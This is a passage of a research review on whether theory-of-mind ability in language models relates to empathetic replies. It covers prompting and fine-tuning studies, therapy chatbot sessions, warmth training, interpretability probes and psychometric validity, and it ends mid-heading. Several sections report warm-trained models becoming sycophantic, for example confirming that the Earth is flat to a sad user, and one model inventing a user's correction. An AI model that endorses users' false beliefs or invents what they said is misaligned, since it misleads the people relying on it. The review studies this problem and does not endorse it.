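In *Does Theory of Mind Improvement Really Benefit Human-AI Interactions?*, Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026) applied four existing methods to GPT-4o and the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B. Two of the methods are prompts. "Foresee and Reflect" tells the model to work out what the user needs, predict follow-up questions and answer them in advance. The perspective-taking prompt tells it to consider what the user knows, wants and assumes, then tailor its answer.

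The other two methods train the model on stories about who knows what, including some from ExploreToM. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce the right answers. In reinforcement learning, it writes out its reasoning and an answer, and is rewarded for good responses. Gong and colleagues couldn't do this with GPT-4o. To make the stories more like a conversation, they replaced the main character's name with "I". One question is about which room "I" think Liam will search for a letter opener, and the training answer is just "hotel lobby".

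They then tested the models on two kinds of task. The first has a definite goal, such as solving a math or physics problem with a user, editing a document or writing code. No method produced a statistically significant improvement on these. GPT-4o's accuracy on the question-answering tasks rose from 83.2% to 83.4% with the best method. Fine-tuning on stories lowered Llama's physics score from 74.8% to 68.2%. These tasks may be a weak test of belief-tracking, though, since knowing what confuses a user about physics doesn't help a model that can't solve the problem.

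The second kind is emotional support. Gong and colleagues used 300 conversations from MentalChat16K, which covers counseling for conditions such as depression and anxiety, and 300 from ESC, a broader emotional-support dataset. They scored replies for empathy and six other qualities, and average scores ranged from about 5.5 to 8.5. GPT-4o's empathy score started at 6.52 on MentalChat16K and 6.73 on ESC, and Llama's at 7.04 and 7.29. The table shows how much each method changed these scores, along with its effect on Hi-ToM, the benchmark of beliefs about beliefs. "n.s." means not statistically significant.

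| | Hi-ToM (percentage points) | Empathy, MentalChat16K | Empathy, ESC |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, Foresee and Reflect | +1.7 | +0.33 | +0.19 |
| GPT-4o, perspective-taking | +2.3 | +0.39 | +0.16 |
| GPT-4o, fine-tuning | +3.0 | +0.04 (n.s.) | +0.14 |
| Llama, Foresee and Reflect | +5.3 | +0.10 | +0.06 (n.s.) |
| Llama, perspective-taking | +4.0 | +0.20 | +0.16 |
| Llama, fine-tuning | +4.6 | +0.01 (n.s.) | +0.02 (n.s.) |
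| Llama, reinforcement learning | Trained on it | +0.10 | +0.09 |

GPT-4o's best scores were 6.91 on MentalChat16K and 6.92 on ESC, both below Llama's starting scores. GPT-4o did better on the belief questions, scoring 49% on Hi-ToM compared with Llama's 34%. A single shared ability can't explain why each model beat the other on one measure, but a difference in style could if Llama writes more effusively.

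### Better understanding or a different style?

Gong and colleagues describe a reply as the result of two steps:

$$z\sim P_{\text{ToM}}(\cdot\mid D,T),\qquad u\sim\pi(\cdot\mid D,T,z)$$

A method could raise empathy scores by improving the model's guess about the user's state of mind, or by changing how the model writes while its guess stays the same. The tests score only the reply, so they can't show which of these caused the improvement.

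The prompts could easily change the writing. Foresee and Reflect specifies a "helpful, engaging, and supportive tone". The perspective-taking prompt doesn't, but it instructs the model to adapt its style and level of detail to the user. In one conversation, a user mentions taking photos at an art gallery. The original model offers to answer any questions, while the prompted models guess what the user might want to know. Gong and colleagues see this as a shift toward proactive listening, but Foresee and Reflect instructs the model to do that. A useful control would have been a prompt that specified a supportive tone without mentioning the user's perspective.

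The sizes of the gains also suggest that style matters. Fine-tuning gave GPT-4o its largest gain on Hi-ToM but its smallest gains in empathy, while the perspective-taking prompt gave Llama its smallest gain on Hi-ToM and its largest gains in empathy. That prompt also slightly lowered both models' scores on ToMi, an older set of false-belief stories.

Fine-tuning on belief stories is a cleaner test because the training answers contain nothing about tone or support. It made no significant difference to empathy in three of the four comparisons. The exception was GPT-4o on ESC, where empathy rose by 0.14, which is unlikely to be chance. But its scores for listening, open-mindedness and ethics rose by about as much, so the training didn't improve empathy in particular. It is also unclear why a real gain in understanding people would show up on ESC but not on MentalChat16K, since the two datasets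 cover similar topics.

This doesn't show that belief-tracking is useless for empathy. The fine-tuning raised Hi-ToM scores by only three to five points, so a large effect on replies would have been surprising. Training a model to answer in two words could also have made its replies slightly worse, hiding any benefit from better belief-tracking.

Reinforcement learning is a stronger test in one respect, because it raised Llama's ToMi score from 60.5% to 80.6%. Llama's empathy scores rose by about a tenth of a point, roughly half as much as with the perspective-taking prompt. If better belief-tracking makes replies more empathetic, the effect in this model was small.

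Both kinds of training also lowered some of Llama's scores. Its ethical score fell by 0.27 on MentalChat16K and 0.16 on ESC after fine-tuning, and by 0.35 and 0.40 after reinforcement learning. Its score for overall support quality fell too. GPT-4o's ethical score rose after fine-tuning, so better belief-tracking itself probably didn't cause the losses. They may be side effects of training a small model on a narrow set of stories. A control model trained on similar stories with only factual questions would have helped to settle this.

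### Did people notice?

Gong and colleagues also recruited 100 people to talk with either the GPT-4o or the Llama versions about a problem that mattered to them, such as a job crisis or academic pressure. In each of three rounds, participants ranked anonymous replies from all the versions, and the conversation continued from the reply they liked best.

Participants ranked the two prompted versions slightly above the original in both model families, but the differences were not statistically significant (p = 0.52 for GPT-4o and 0.94 for Llama). The GPT-4o versions had average ranks from 2.43 to 2.56, where 1 is best and 4 is worst. The fine-tuned GPT-4o ranked slightly below the original.

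With about 50 people per family, the study could have missed a small preference. People may also have wanted different things, in which case their preferences would cancel out even if each person could tell the replies apart. Because every version continued from the same winning reply, no version could build its own understanding of a person over the conversation. The study is good evidence against a large, widely shared benefit, but much weaker evidence against a small one.

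### Empathy and adaptation in full counseling sessions

A model that responds well to one message might still fail to understand a person over a half-hour conversation. In *Therapy as an NLP Task*, Iftikhar, Ransom and colleagues (2024) noted that models seemed to write better single empathetic replies than human counselors, but that few researchers had studied whole sessions.

For *Exploring the therapeutic competencies of large language models*, Herbener, Zachariae and colleagues (2026) gave 65 young adults with mild to moderate distress one half-hour chatbot session of cognitive behavioral therapy, which helps people identify and change unhelpful thoughts. Dolan (2026) reports the results in *Study finds AI chatbots can conduct basic therapy sessions*. Trained graduate students rated the session transcripts on a standard scale of therapist competence, where 40 out of 66 counts as acceptable.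 The chatbot scored at least 40 in 30 of the 65. Its adjusted average was 38.1, compared with 40.3 for human practitioners in 18 earlier studies.

The chatbot scored higher than the human practitioners on general skills such as communicating empathy and validating feelings. It was weaker at identifying key beliefs, guiding people toward their own insights and adapting its methods to the individual. We would expect this pattern if a model can sound empathetic without working out much about the particular person.

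However, the "key beliefs" in this kind of therapy differ from those in a false-belief task. A student who is anxious about presentations might believe that stumbling over one word would make everyone think she's stupid. She may never have put this into words, so the chatbot has to infer it, not just track what she has and hasn't heard. The comparison with people is also indirect. The human scores came from other studies with other clients, the raters knew they were rating a chatbot, and the scale was designed for audio or video recordings of therapists.

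Herbener told Dolan that the standard scale may also miss chatbots' tendency to affirm users too readily. This matters because therapists often need to challenge a client's beliefs.

### Training models to be warmer

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested whether training language models to be warm makes them more sycophantic, meaning more likely to endorse what a user believes even when it's wrong. Their paper, *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, is the final version of *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*.

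They started with 1,617 real conversations between people and ChatGPT and had GPT-4o rewrite the 3,667 replies in a warmer style while keeping the content the same. They then fine-tuned five models, ranging from Llama-3.1-8B to GPT-4o, on the rewritten replies. To check that the models had become warmer, they used human ratings and an automatic measure that compares how likely a reply's words are after "My friend said" and after "The stranger said".

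The warm models' error rates rose on all four tests, by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on questions that invite common misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia. The average increase was 7.4 points, and it grew to 11.9 when the user expressed sadness.

When users stated a false belief along with the question, the warm models' error rate was 11 percentage points higher than the originals'. The claim that warm models are more sycophantic is based on this result. But the warm models' error rate was about seven points higher even on plain questions, so the stated belief seems to account for only about four of the 11 points.

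Ibrahim and colleagues ran several checks to see whether warmth was really the cause:

- The warm models did about as well as the originals on general knowledge and math tests, except for Llama-3.1-8B, which lost 8.6 points on general knowledge.
- Their replies were shorter, but adjusting for length reduced the average increase in errors only to 7.0 points.
- Three of the larger models, fine-tuned on the same conversations in a cold style, did about as well as the originals or better.
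- Simply instructing models to be warm had similar but weaker and less consistent effects.

The cold versions are the most important check because they show that fine-tuning on these conversations doesn't always reduce accuracy. But the cold replies were also more direct and concise, which might help a model answer factual questions, so comparing warm and cold training can't show what training in an ordinary tone would do.

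### A control with a neutral tone

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) added that comparison in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*. They built a larger dataset of 15,870 conversations from the same public source and fine-tuned three models of about 8 billion parameters. In one version of the training data the replies were unchanged, in another they were all warm, and in a third their tone depended on the type of question.

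The table compares the neutral and warm versions with the models before fine-tuning. Accuracy is averaged over trivia, medical questions and common misconceptions, which both studies tested. The empathy scores are an AI judge's ratings of replies to mental-health questions. The original models scored between 3.47 and 3.95.

| | Accuracy, neutral (percentage points) | Accuracy, warm (percentage points) | Empathy, neutral | Empathy, warm |
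|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −4.3 | −6.0 | −0.22 | +0.81 |
| Qwen3-8B | −5.7 | −6.3 | −0.91 | +0.05 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (8B) | −9.0 | −5.3 | −0.36 | +0.94 |

Accuracy fell by about six points on average with either tone. Shi and colleagues conclude that the drop came mainly from a mismatch between the training conversations and the test questions, not from warmth. Warm models trained on a smaller dataset that resembled the test questions lost almost no accuracy on these three tests.

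The table also contains a reversed association, the pattern that Dunn and Kirsner recommended looking for. Accuracy and empathy both fell after neutral training, but after warm training accuracy fell while empathy rose, clearly so in Llama and DeepSeek. At least two processes must therefore be involved, although this evidence concerns factual accuracy, not belief-tracking.

The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. Small models may lose accuracy with almost any fine-tuning of this kind, especially with ten times as many conversations. Ibrahim and colleagues tried cold training only on models with at least 32 billion parameters, and only their smallest model lost general knowledge. Shi and colleagues also used the original ChatGPT text for their neutral replies, whereas GPT-4o had rewritten all the warm and cold replies in the earlier study. If the rewriting improved the replies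 in other ways, the neutral control would look worse than it should.

Some of Shi and colleagues' own results still suggest that warmth itself can lower reliability. Asking GPT-4o-mini to be warm in every reply lowered its trivia score from 73% to 62%. Mismatched training data can't explain this drop, because a prompt doesn't retrain the model. However, the scoring required an exact match, so chattier answers may account for part of it. Training on the smaller dataset with a warm tone also lowered all three models' scores on a test of honesty under pressure, by 9 to 23 points. That experiment had no neutral version, but every model scored higher on honesty when the tone matched the question than when it was always warm.

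The study provides little evidence about sycophancy, the part of the dispute closest to belief-tracking. On its sycophancy test, the original models resisted agreeing with the user only 4–6% of the time, so their scores could hardly fall any further even if warmth made them more sycophantic.

I think ordinary side effects of fine-tuning explain most of the lost accuracy in small models, and that warmth probably adds to the loss in larger ones. It is less certain whether warmth makes models more sycophantic, because only Ibrahim and colleagues had a test with enough room to detect an increase, and they had no neutral control.

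### Agreeing with a belief is not losing track of it

A model has to register a user's belief before it can agree with it, so sycophancy is not a failure of theory of mind. In Ibrahim and colleagues' example, a user who is feeling down asks whether the Earth is flat and adds that they think it is. The warm model offers sympathy and then confirms that the Earth is flat. It has identified the user's belief correctly, but it gives that belief as the answer to a factual question.

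Suppose the dog's owner had written to the clinic's chatbot, "It's just an infection, isn't it?" Tracking her belief and endorsing it would then come apart like this:

| Reply | Tracks her belief | Endorses her belief |
|---|---|---|
| "I'm so sorry about Biscuit's lymphoma." | No | No |
| "I'm sure that's all it is." | Yes | Yes |
| "I can see why you're hoping so. The vet will go through the result with you tomorrow." | Yes | No |

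The second reply is warm and fits what she knows, but it gives her false hope. The third avoids both mistakes. To write it reliably, the chatbot has to keep what she believes separate from what is in the dog's file.

Sycophancy tests also reward answers that follow reality over the user's belief, whereas false-belief tests reward answers that follow a character's belief over reality. A model that leaned toward whatever people believe would do badly on sycophancy tests and might even improve on false-belief tests. True-belief controls wouldn't reveal this bias, because belief and reality agree in them, but a question about reality, such as where the cat is now, could.

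Some agreement could still involve a failure to track beliefs, because a model might treat the user's statement as fact. Researchers could check by asking the model separately what is true and what the user thinks. The honesty test that Shi and colleagues used does part of this by comparing what a model says under pressure with what it says when asked directly, but it covers only the model's beliefs, not the user's.

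Neither warmth study included a false-belief test, and no study seems to have given one to the same model before and after warmth training. The available evidence gives little basis for predicting how such training would affect belief-tracking. Most of Ibrahim and colleagues' warm models kept their general knowledge and math skills, so they may also have kept the ability to follow a story. But in Shi and colleagues' study, both kinds of fine-tuning lowered DeepSeek's math score by more than 20 points, and damage that broad could easily affect belief-tracking too.

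One sample reply in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* suggests that it is worth checking whether warm models invent things the user said. Asked who resigned as leader of the Scottish National Party in July 2000, a warm version of Mistral-Small apologizes for an earlier mix-up, thanks the user for pointing it out and names the wrong politician. The question as printed doesn't correct anything, so the model seems to have invented the correction. A test of factual accuracy would count only the wrong name as an error.

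## Are beliefs and emotions represented separately inside models?

Researchers have not yet settled whether models represent beliefs and emotions separately. The most direct case against separation comes from a study whose evidence doesn't support its conclusion, and most studies that find a separation compare something other than beliefs and emotions.

### Does emotional processing produce the belief answers?

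Chulo and Joshi (2026), in *Decomposing Theory of Mind*, argue that language models work out beliefs by way of emotional understanding. Bortoletto and colleagues had already shown that steering can improve answers about beliefs, and Chulo and Joshi wanted to know what else changes inside a model when it does. They studied Gemma-3-4B, a small Google model, in three steps:

1. They had the model write 31,500 short first-person examples of 45 mental activities, such as questioning an assumption or perceiving an emotion, and trained a probe to detect each activity.
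2. They built a steering direction from BigToM stories, like the one about Noor the barista, by comparing the model's internal activity on right and wrong statements of what a character believes.
3. They asked the model 1,000 false-belief questions with and without steering, and counted in how many of 11 middle layers each probe detected its activity.

Steering raised accuracy from 32.5% to 46.7%. After steering, probes detected emotional activities in more layers and several analytical activities in fewer. Chulo and Joshi conclude that emotional understanding, not analytical reasoning, "mediates" theory of mind in language models.

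Both scores are below the 50% expected from guessing between two possible answers. Without steering, the model chose the wrong answer, the one that matches reality, about two thirds of the time. Anything that weakened this preference would raise the score, even if it only made the answers more random. The steering corrected 217 answers, but the total rose by only 142, so it must also have made 75 correct answers wrong.

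Chulo and Joshi used true-belief stories to build the direction but scored only false-belief ones, which makes it harder to tell whether the model was tracking beliefs better or just favouring the real situation less. Scoring only false-belief stories can hide a loss of accuracy on true-belief ones. When Zhu and colleagues had Mistral-7B infer a character's belief from an action, their most effective steering direction doubled false-belief accuracy from 22% to 44% but cut true-belief accuracy from 91% to 61%. Chulo and Joshi also don't say whether they excluded the stories used to build their direction from the test.

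Even if the model did track beliefs better, the rise in emotional activity might not be the reason. The probes read the same internal activity that the steering alters, so adding the direction could raise some probe readings without the activity they measure affecting the answers. To show that the steering works through emotional activity, researchers would have to block that activity during steering and see whether the gain disappeared. A simpler check would be to test whether emotional activity rose more in the 217 stories with corrected answers than in those where the answer stayed the same. Chulo and Joshi report averages over all 1,000 stories and do not report a comparison with a random direction.

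The size of the effect is also uncertain because the paper's abstract and results section give different figures. The table shows the average change in the number of layers.

| Activity | Abstract | Results |
|---|---|---|
| Perceiving emotions | +2.23 | +1.73 |
| Valuing emotions | +2.20 | +0.85 |
| Questioning | −0.78 | −1.24 |
| Looking for the single best solution | −1.59 | −1.13 |

Chulo and Joshi took readings at three points: when the model saw the question, after a right answer, and after a wrong answer. The two sets of figures may come from different points, but they don't say. The signs agree, but using the lower figure, valuing emotions rose only about half as much as generating hypotheses (+1.63), which isn't an emotional activity. On average, creative activities rose about as much as emotional ones.

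It is also unclear what the probes detect. A probe trained on invented first-person stories about noticing feelings might respond to any passage about somebody's mind, including a story about what Noor believes. "Perspective-taking" is also classified as one of the analytical activities, so a fall in the analytical average is poor evidence that the model relied less on reasoning about other people.

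Chulo and Joshi point out that beliefs and emotions also share brain activity in people, citing the 2014 scanning study by Corradi-Dell'Acqua and colleagues. But that study found only partial overlap, and it doesn't show which process drives the other.

### Do social questions share neurons?

In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) give better evidence for partial overlap. They tested six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters on 46 tasks involving language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning or social reasoning. Each layer of these models has attention heads and thousands of small units called neurons, and the researchers looked for the neurons that mattered most to each task.

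They used pairs of nearly identical prompts with different answers. In one pair, Ali has just won or just lost a competition, and the model has to say how Ali feels. A neuron ranks highly if its activity differs between the two prompts and the model's answer is sensitive to that difference:

$$\text{importance}=(\text{activity on prompt 1}-\text{activity on prompt 2})\times(\text{sensitivity of the answer})$$

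For each task, Han and colleagues listed the top 0.1% of the neurons that supported the right answer. They then measured the overlap between every pair of lists by dividing the number of neurons on both lists by the number on either. The overlap averaged 8.6% between two social tasks and 3.0% between a social task and a non-social one.

Of the nine social tasks, three concern emotions, one beliefs, one goals, and four relationships and norms. Questions about beliefs and emotions may therefore share more neurons with each other than with arithmetic. But the 8.6% overlap is an average over all the social tasks, so overlap could be high among the emotion tasks and low between emotions and beliefs. Social tasks also overlapped less with one another than tasks within any of the other three groups did.

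The researchers then altered the activity of the neurons that mattered to one task and tested the models on another. Disrupting neurons that mattered to one social task lowered accuracy by 7.9 points on other social tasks and by 2.0 points on non-social ones. This difference was not statistically significant, but the corresponding differences for the other three kinds of task were.

The belief task is also very simple. For example, the model must say whether Ali, who is in a bakery and sees a candle inside, believes or doubts that the candle is in the bakery. It can answer from the candle's location, without tracking Ali's belief separately. This may be one reason why Han and colleagues found social reasoning to be largely separate from computer code, while Sahin and colleagues found that false beliefs and copied lists used mostly the same attention heads. Sahin and colleagues used tasks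 that required the model to retrieve outdated information, and they examined heads instead of neurons. Emotion questions might share neurons with simple belief questions without using the heads that handle outdated beliefs.

### From the user's emotion to the reply

A model can register a user's emotion without expressing it in its reply. Bollepally and colleagues studied both in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. Their best emotion probe scored nine points higher overall than a classifier that used only the words, but the advantage varied a lot between emotions. The model's internal activity helped distinguish "devastated" from "sad" (75.5%, against 66.7% from words alone) but not "afraid" from "terrified" (60.3% against 61.4%).

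The researchers then had the model reply to 200 messages and measured how closely each message and each reply matched the direction for the user's emotion. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. The average similarity fell from 0.239 for the messages to 0.125 for the replies. It fell most when the user was furious (by 0.269) or angry (by 0.229), hardly changed when the user was hopeful, and rose slightly when the user was grateful.

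A lower score doesn't make a reply less empathetic. Suppose a dog owner writes to the vet clinic in a fury because it has lost a blood sample. The chatbot could reply in several ways:

| Reply | Matches the anger | Acknowledges the anger |
|---|---|---|
| "That's outrageous! I'd be livid!" | Yes | Yes |
| "You have every right to be angry. We should have told you straight away." | No | Yes |
| "Please call during opening hours to book another test." | No | No |

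Most people would probably find the middle reply more supportive than the last, but both are calm and could score equally low on alignment with anger. Bollepally and colleagues acknowledge that a calmer reply may be appropriate, and that they would need human ratings to know whether it is. They also instruct the model to act as a medical assistant and answer in one or two sentences, which encourages a calm tone.

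The main comparison can't show that the model lost track of the user's emotion, either. The researchers scored each reply by running its text through the model without the user's message. This measures the tone of the reply, not what the model represented about the user while writing it. The directions were also imprecise. Even on the users' own messages, the direction for the correct emotion scored highest only 50.5% of the time. Some messages contain almost no clue to the emotion, such as one labeled "furious" in which the user says only that they spent five hours baking a cake.

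There is evidence that a larger model represents the two speakers' emotions separately. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (2026), Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues at Anthropic studied the company's own Claude Sonnet 4.5, using dialogues in which the two speakers' emotions varied independently. They found one set of directions for the current speaker's emotions and another, nearly perpendicular set for the other speaker's.

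They also wrote eight prompts for which a good reply should express a different emotion from the user's. Emotional activity at the end of the user's message had a correlation of only 0.11 with activity just before Claude's reply. In all eight cases, activity associated with "loving" rose before the reply, including when the user complained that Claude's last answer had been useless. So a model can prepare a calm or caring reply and still have a separate record of the user's anger. Llama-3.2-3B is much smaller and may do this less well.

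*Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) questions how closely these patterns resemble human emotions, partly because the brain signatures of human emotions vary much more. That dispute doesn't affect the finding that Claude distinguishes between speakers.

One of the Anthropic experiments is more relevant to beliefs, although the researchers didn't design it to study them. A user says they feel great after taking Tylenol and asks for help getting more. When the researchers raised the dose in the message from 1,000 to a dangerous 8,000 milligrams, the model's activity associated with "terrified" rose. The user is cheerful and apparently unaware of the danger, so this activity tracked the danger rather than the user's feelings or beliefs.

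That is useful in an overdose, because a good reply should be urgent. But a similar response to the lymphoma in the dog's file could push the clinic's chatbot to offer condolences before the owner has heard the news. This kind of emotional activity is therefore not a reliable guide to what a person knows. The experiment didn't include questions about the user's beliefs, so it doesn't show whether Claude was tracking those separately.

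### Can researchers steer empathy?

If a direction in a model's activity controls how caring its replies sound, researchers could change the activity along that direction and see whether belief-tracking changes too. *Detection ≠ Reliable Control* (Jisun, 2026) looked for two such directions in Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2.5-7B, one for EPITOME's interpretations scale, which the study treats as cognitive empathy, and one for its emotional reactions scale, which it treats as affective empathy. Each direction was the average difference in a model's activity between 100 high-scoring and 100 low-scoring exchanges.

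Both directions distinguished high-scoring from low-scoring exchanges in all three models. This could have reflected typical phrases, so Jisun estimated how much of the difference the text alone could predict and removed that part, but a clear difference remained.

Using the directions to change replies was less successful. Jisun added each one while the models replied to 40 emotional and 10 neutral prompts, then scored the replies with an EPITOME classifier. This is how much the affective direction raised the affective score, which runs from 0 to 2:

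| | Rise in score | Rise as a share of the normal gap between emotional and neutral prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 0.29 | 26% |
| Llama | 0.11 | 8% |
| Gemma | 0.05 | 4% |

Llama's small rise is also less certain than Qwen's, because it appeared only at a layer where the direction was more mixed up with wording.

Several controls suggest that the effect in Qwen was real and fairly specific. The cognitive direction didn't raise the affective score in any model, and 12 random directions of the same strength raised it by only 0.016 on average in Qwen. However, the affective direction and the classifier both came from EPITOME's labels, so steering may simply have added the kind of emotional language that the classifier rewards. Jisun asked six volunteers to compare replies, but they couldn't reliably identify the warmer one even in pairs written to differ in warmth, so their judgments can't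 show whether people would notice the effect of steering.

The scores may understate that effect because the models already replied warmly to most emotional prompts, which left little room for improvement. Scores on the neutral prompts had room to rise, but steering hardly raised them, perhaps because factual questions seldom call for comfort. A fairer test would use emotional prompts that the model normally answers coldly.

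Adding the cognitive direction had no measurable effect on the cognitive score, but the classifier may not have been able to detect one. Jisun wrote 16 pairs of equally warm replies in which only one reply showed a specific understanding of the person's experience. The classifier scored that reply higher in 11 of the 16 pairs, which is not reliably better than guessing. In a separate test on 617 labeled exchanges, it never gave the middle score on the cognitive scale.

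In Gemma, removing the cognitive direction lowered the cognitive score from 0.31 to 0.11 while the affective score stayed close to its maximum, which looks like a dissociation. But a small loss can go undetected when scores are near the maximum, and the replies were also about a third shorter. Adjusting for length made little difference to the drop in the classifier's score, but length explained most of the drop in GPT-4o's ratings of the same replies. Removing the directions had no clear effect in Llama or Qwen, though those tests were too small to reliably detect anything but a large effect.

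Even a clear result here would only separate two aspects of empathetic response quality. It would not separate empathy from belief-tracking, because the clinic's condolence would also get full marks on the "cognitive" scale.

### Claims of having a mind

*Theory of Mind and Self-Attributions of Mentality are Dissociable in LLMs* (Kim, Street and colleagues, 2026; not the FANToM team) reports that theory of mind in language models can be separated from their tendency to attribute minds to themselves. Developers often train chatbots not to claim consciousness or feelings. People use theory of mind to understand themselves as well as others, so this training might also make a model worse at understanding people.

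The researchers compared three small models with and without the influence of their safety training. Without it, the models rated themselves about two points higher on a 0-to-10 scale for traits such as consciousness and agency. They also attributed more of a mind to robots, animals and the ocean. Their theory-of-mind scores didn't change significantly.

This is weak evidence about empathetic response quality. A model can write kind or curt replies whether or not it claims to have feelings, and the study didn't test supportive replies. Some of its theory-of-mind tests also don't isolate beliefs. On MoToMQA, a gain on statements about thoughts could cancel out a loss on statements about feelings.

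A result that is not significant also doesn't rule out a change. The table shows how theory-of-mind scores changed, in percentage points, without the influence of safety training. The approximate 95% intervals are the change plus or minus 1.96 times the reported standard error.

| Test | Change | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| MoToMQA | +2.4 | −5.0 to +9.7 |
| Hi-ToM | −4.2 | −9.1 to +0.8 |
| SimpleToM | +0.8 | −2.4 to +3.9 |

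All three intervals include zero, so the data are compatible with no change, but the Hi-ToM result is also compatible with a drop of nine points. To show that scores stayed practically the same, researchers have to decide how large a difference would matter and then show that the whole interval falls within that limit. With a limit of five points either way, only the SimpleToM interval would do so.

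The Hi-ToM drop may well be noise, because scores on that test rose by two points when the models answered without reasoning first. But five points is still a reasonable limit. When Gong and colleagues tried to improve theory of mind with prompts and fine-tuning, their largest gain on Hi-ToM was 5.3 points, so a study that can't rule out a nine-point drop could miss a change larger than any of those gains.

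## What would a valid test of the separation look like?

A valid test would compare belief-tracking and empathetic response quality among models of similar general ability, and measure each in more than one format. It would then change one of the two in a model and check whether the other also changed. No study seems to have done all of this. General ability is the main obstacle, because models that are better at one task tend to be better at others too.

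### One factor behind ten benchmarks

*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) analyzed the scores of 156 models on ten benchmarks, including tests of science, math, coding and following instructions. It used factor analysis, which looks for hidden variables that could explain why scores rise and fall together. A single factor explained 75% of the variance, and its correlations with the individual benchmarks ranged from 0.77 to 0.94. None of the ten benchmarks measures empathy, but HEART's ratings of supportive replies correlated at 0.70 with a similar index of general ability.

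Some of this pattern comes from newer and larger models doing better on everything, but most of the shared variation remains after adjusting for either release date or model size. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) found that one component explained 90% of the variance among 19 models on five benchmarks, and 77% after removing the effect of release date. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) found that the average correlation between 19 tasks across 4,395 models fell from 0.64 to 0.48 after adjusting for model size.

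An invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose that belief scores and empathy ratings correlate at 0.60, which looks like good evidence of a link. Suppose also that belief scores correlate at 0.80 with general ability, and empathy ratings at 0.70. The partial correlation estimates how closely belief (B) and empathy (E) would be related among models of equal general ability (G):

$$r_{BE\cdot G}=\frac{r_{BE}-r_{BG}\,r_{EG}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{BG}^2)(1-r_{EG}^2)}}=\frac{0.60-0.80\times 0.70}{\sqrt{0.36\times 0.51}}\approx 0.09$$

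Little of the link remains. But with 20 models, the 95% interval runs from about −0.38 to 0.53, so the data would fit a moderate trade-off, no link, or a substantial positive link. With 90 models, the interval would still run from −0.12 to 0.30. That also assumes the 90 models are independent, but models from the same family share much of their training.

The index of general ability also has to come from tests other than the belief and empathy tests. Krakauer removed the main component from the same five benchmarks that defined it, and found that the remaining correlations were mostly negative, averaging −0.24. Krakauer reads this as a sign of specialization. But the five benchmarks had nearly equal weights in the component, so after it is removed, each model's remaining scores add up to about zero, and the average correlation has to be close to −0.25 whatever the models are like. If belief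 and empathy scores helped to define general ability, they could appear to trade off for the same reason.

*AGC-Bench* (2026) made this kind of adjustment with a separate test. It found a common creativity factor across 83 models, and the factor remained after adjusting for performance on letter-string puzzles. But one kind of puzzle is a narrow measure of general ability, so the remaining factor could still partly reflect general ability.

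### Two abilities in two formats

In 1959, the psychologists Campbell and Fiske proposed a way to tell whether scores on different tests correlate because the tests measure the same ability or because they use the same method. Researchers measure every ability with every method and arrange the correlations in a table called a multitrait-multimethod matrix. Scores for the same ability should correlate across methods, and more strongly than scores for different abilities do, even when the different abilities are measured with the same method.

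To measure belief-tracking, a test could ask models to choose between fixed answers about characters' beliefs and also to explain those beliefs in writing. To measure empathetic response quality, it could ask them to pick the most supportive of four replies and also to write one themselves. An AI judge would grade the written answers. Each model would then have four scores, and comparing each pair of scores across models would give six correlations. The table shows two invented sets of results.

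| Scores compared | What they share | If abilities dominate | If formats dominate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief (choice) and belief (written) | Ability | 0.65 | 0.30 |
| Empathy (choice) and empathy (written) | Ability | 0.60 | 0.25 |
| Belief (choice) and empathy (choice) | Format | 0.40 | 0.65 |
| Belief (written) and empathy (written) | Format and judge | 0.45 | 0.70 |
| Belief (choice) and empathy (written) | Neither | 0.20 | 0.20 |
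| Belief (written) and empathy (choice) | Neither | 0.25 | 0.15 |

If test format affects scores more than ability does, a researcher who ran only the two written tests would find a correlation of 0.70 and might conclude that belief-tracking and empathy are one ability. A researcher who used the usual pairing, multiple-choice belief questions and ratings of written replies, would find a correlation of 0.20 whether format or ability matters more. That result could mean that the abilities are separate or only that the formats differ.

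Real benchmarks do show strong effects of format. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) tested 53 models on 56 benchmarks and adapted Campbell and Fiske's criteria to the results. Among reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks, a shared format predicted agreement between benchmarks about twice as strongly as a shared concept. When the researchers defined format only by whether a benchmark used an AI judge, a shared concept no longer predicted closer agreement. Their analysis didn't control for models' general ability, but general ability alone wouldn't explain why benchmarks with AI judges grouped together.

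They also found a social bias benchmark whose scores correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks. In one of its questions, Maria and John go to the gym, and the model has to say who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell, and a model could miss it through prejudice or poor reasoning. It would be worth checking whether scores on any benchmark labeled "theory of mind" follow reasoning benchmarks in the same way.

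Format can even produce what looks like a double dissociation. Haznitrama and colleagues gave models the same pattern-completion puzzles in two formats. Grok 4 Fast beat GPT-5 by 69% to 54% in multiple choice, but GPT-5 led 60.5% to 55.5% when the models had to write the answer. The second gap is small enough to be noise. Still, if one format had been labeled a test of belief and the other a test of empathy, the crossover would have looked like evidence for two abilities.

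Researchers have applied the matrix to models' personalities since at least *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (2023). That study compared two questionnaires, so its results couldn't show how much of their agreement came from the questionnaire format. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) also had people rate the models' behavior. It treated the human ratings as primary because AI judges may share biases with the models they rate, and it barred AI judges from rating models made by the same developer.

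### When one impression colors every score

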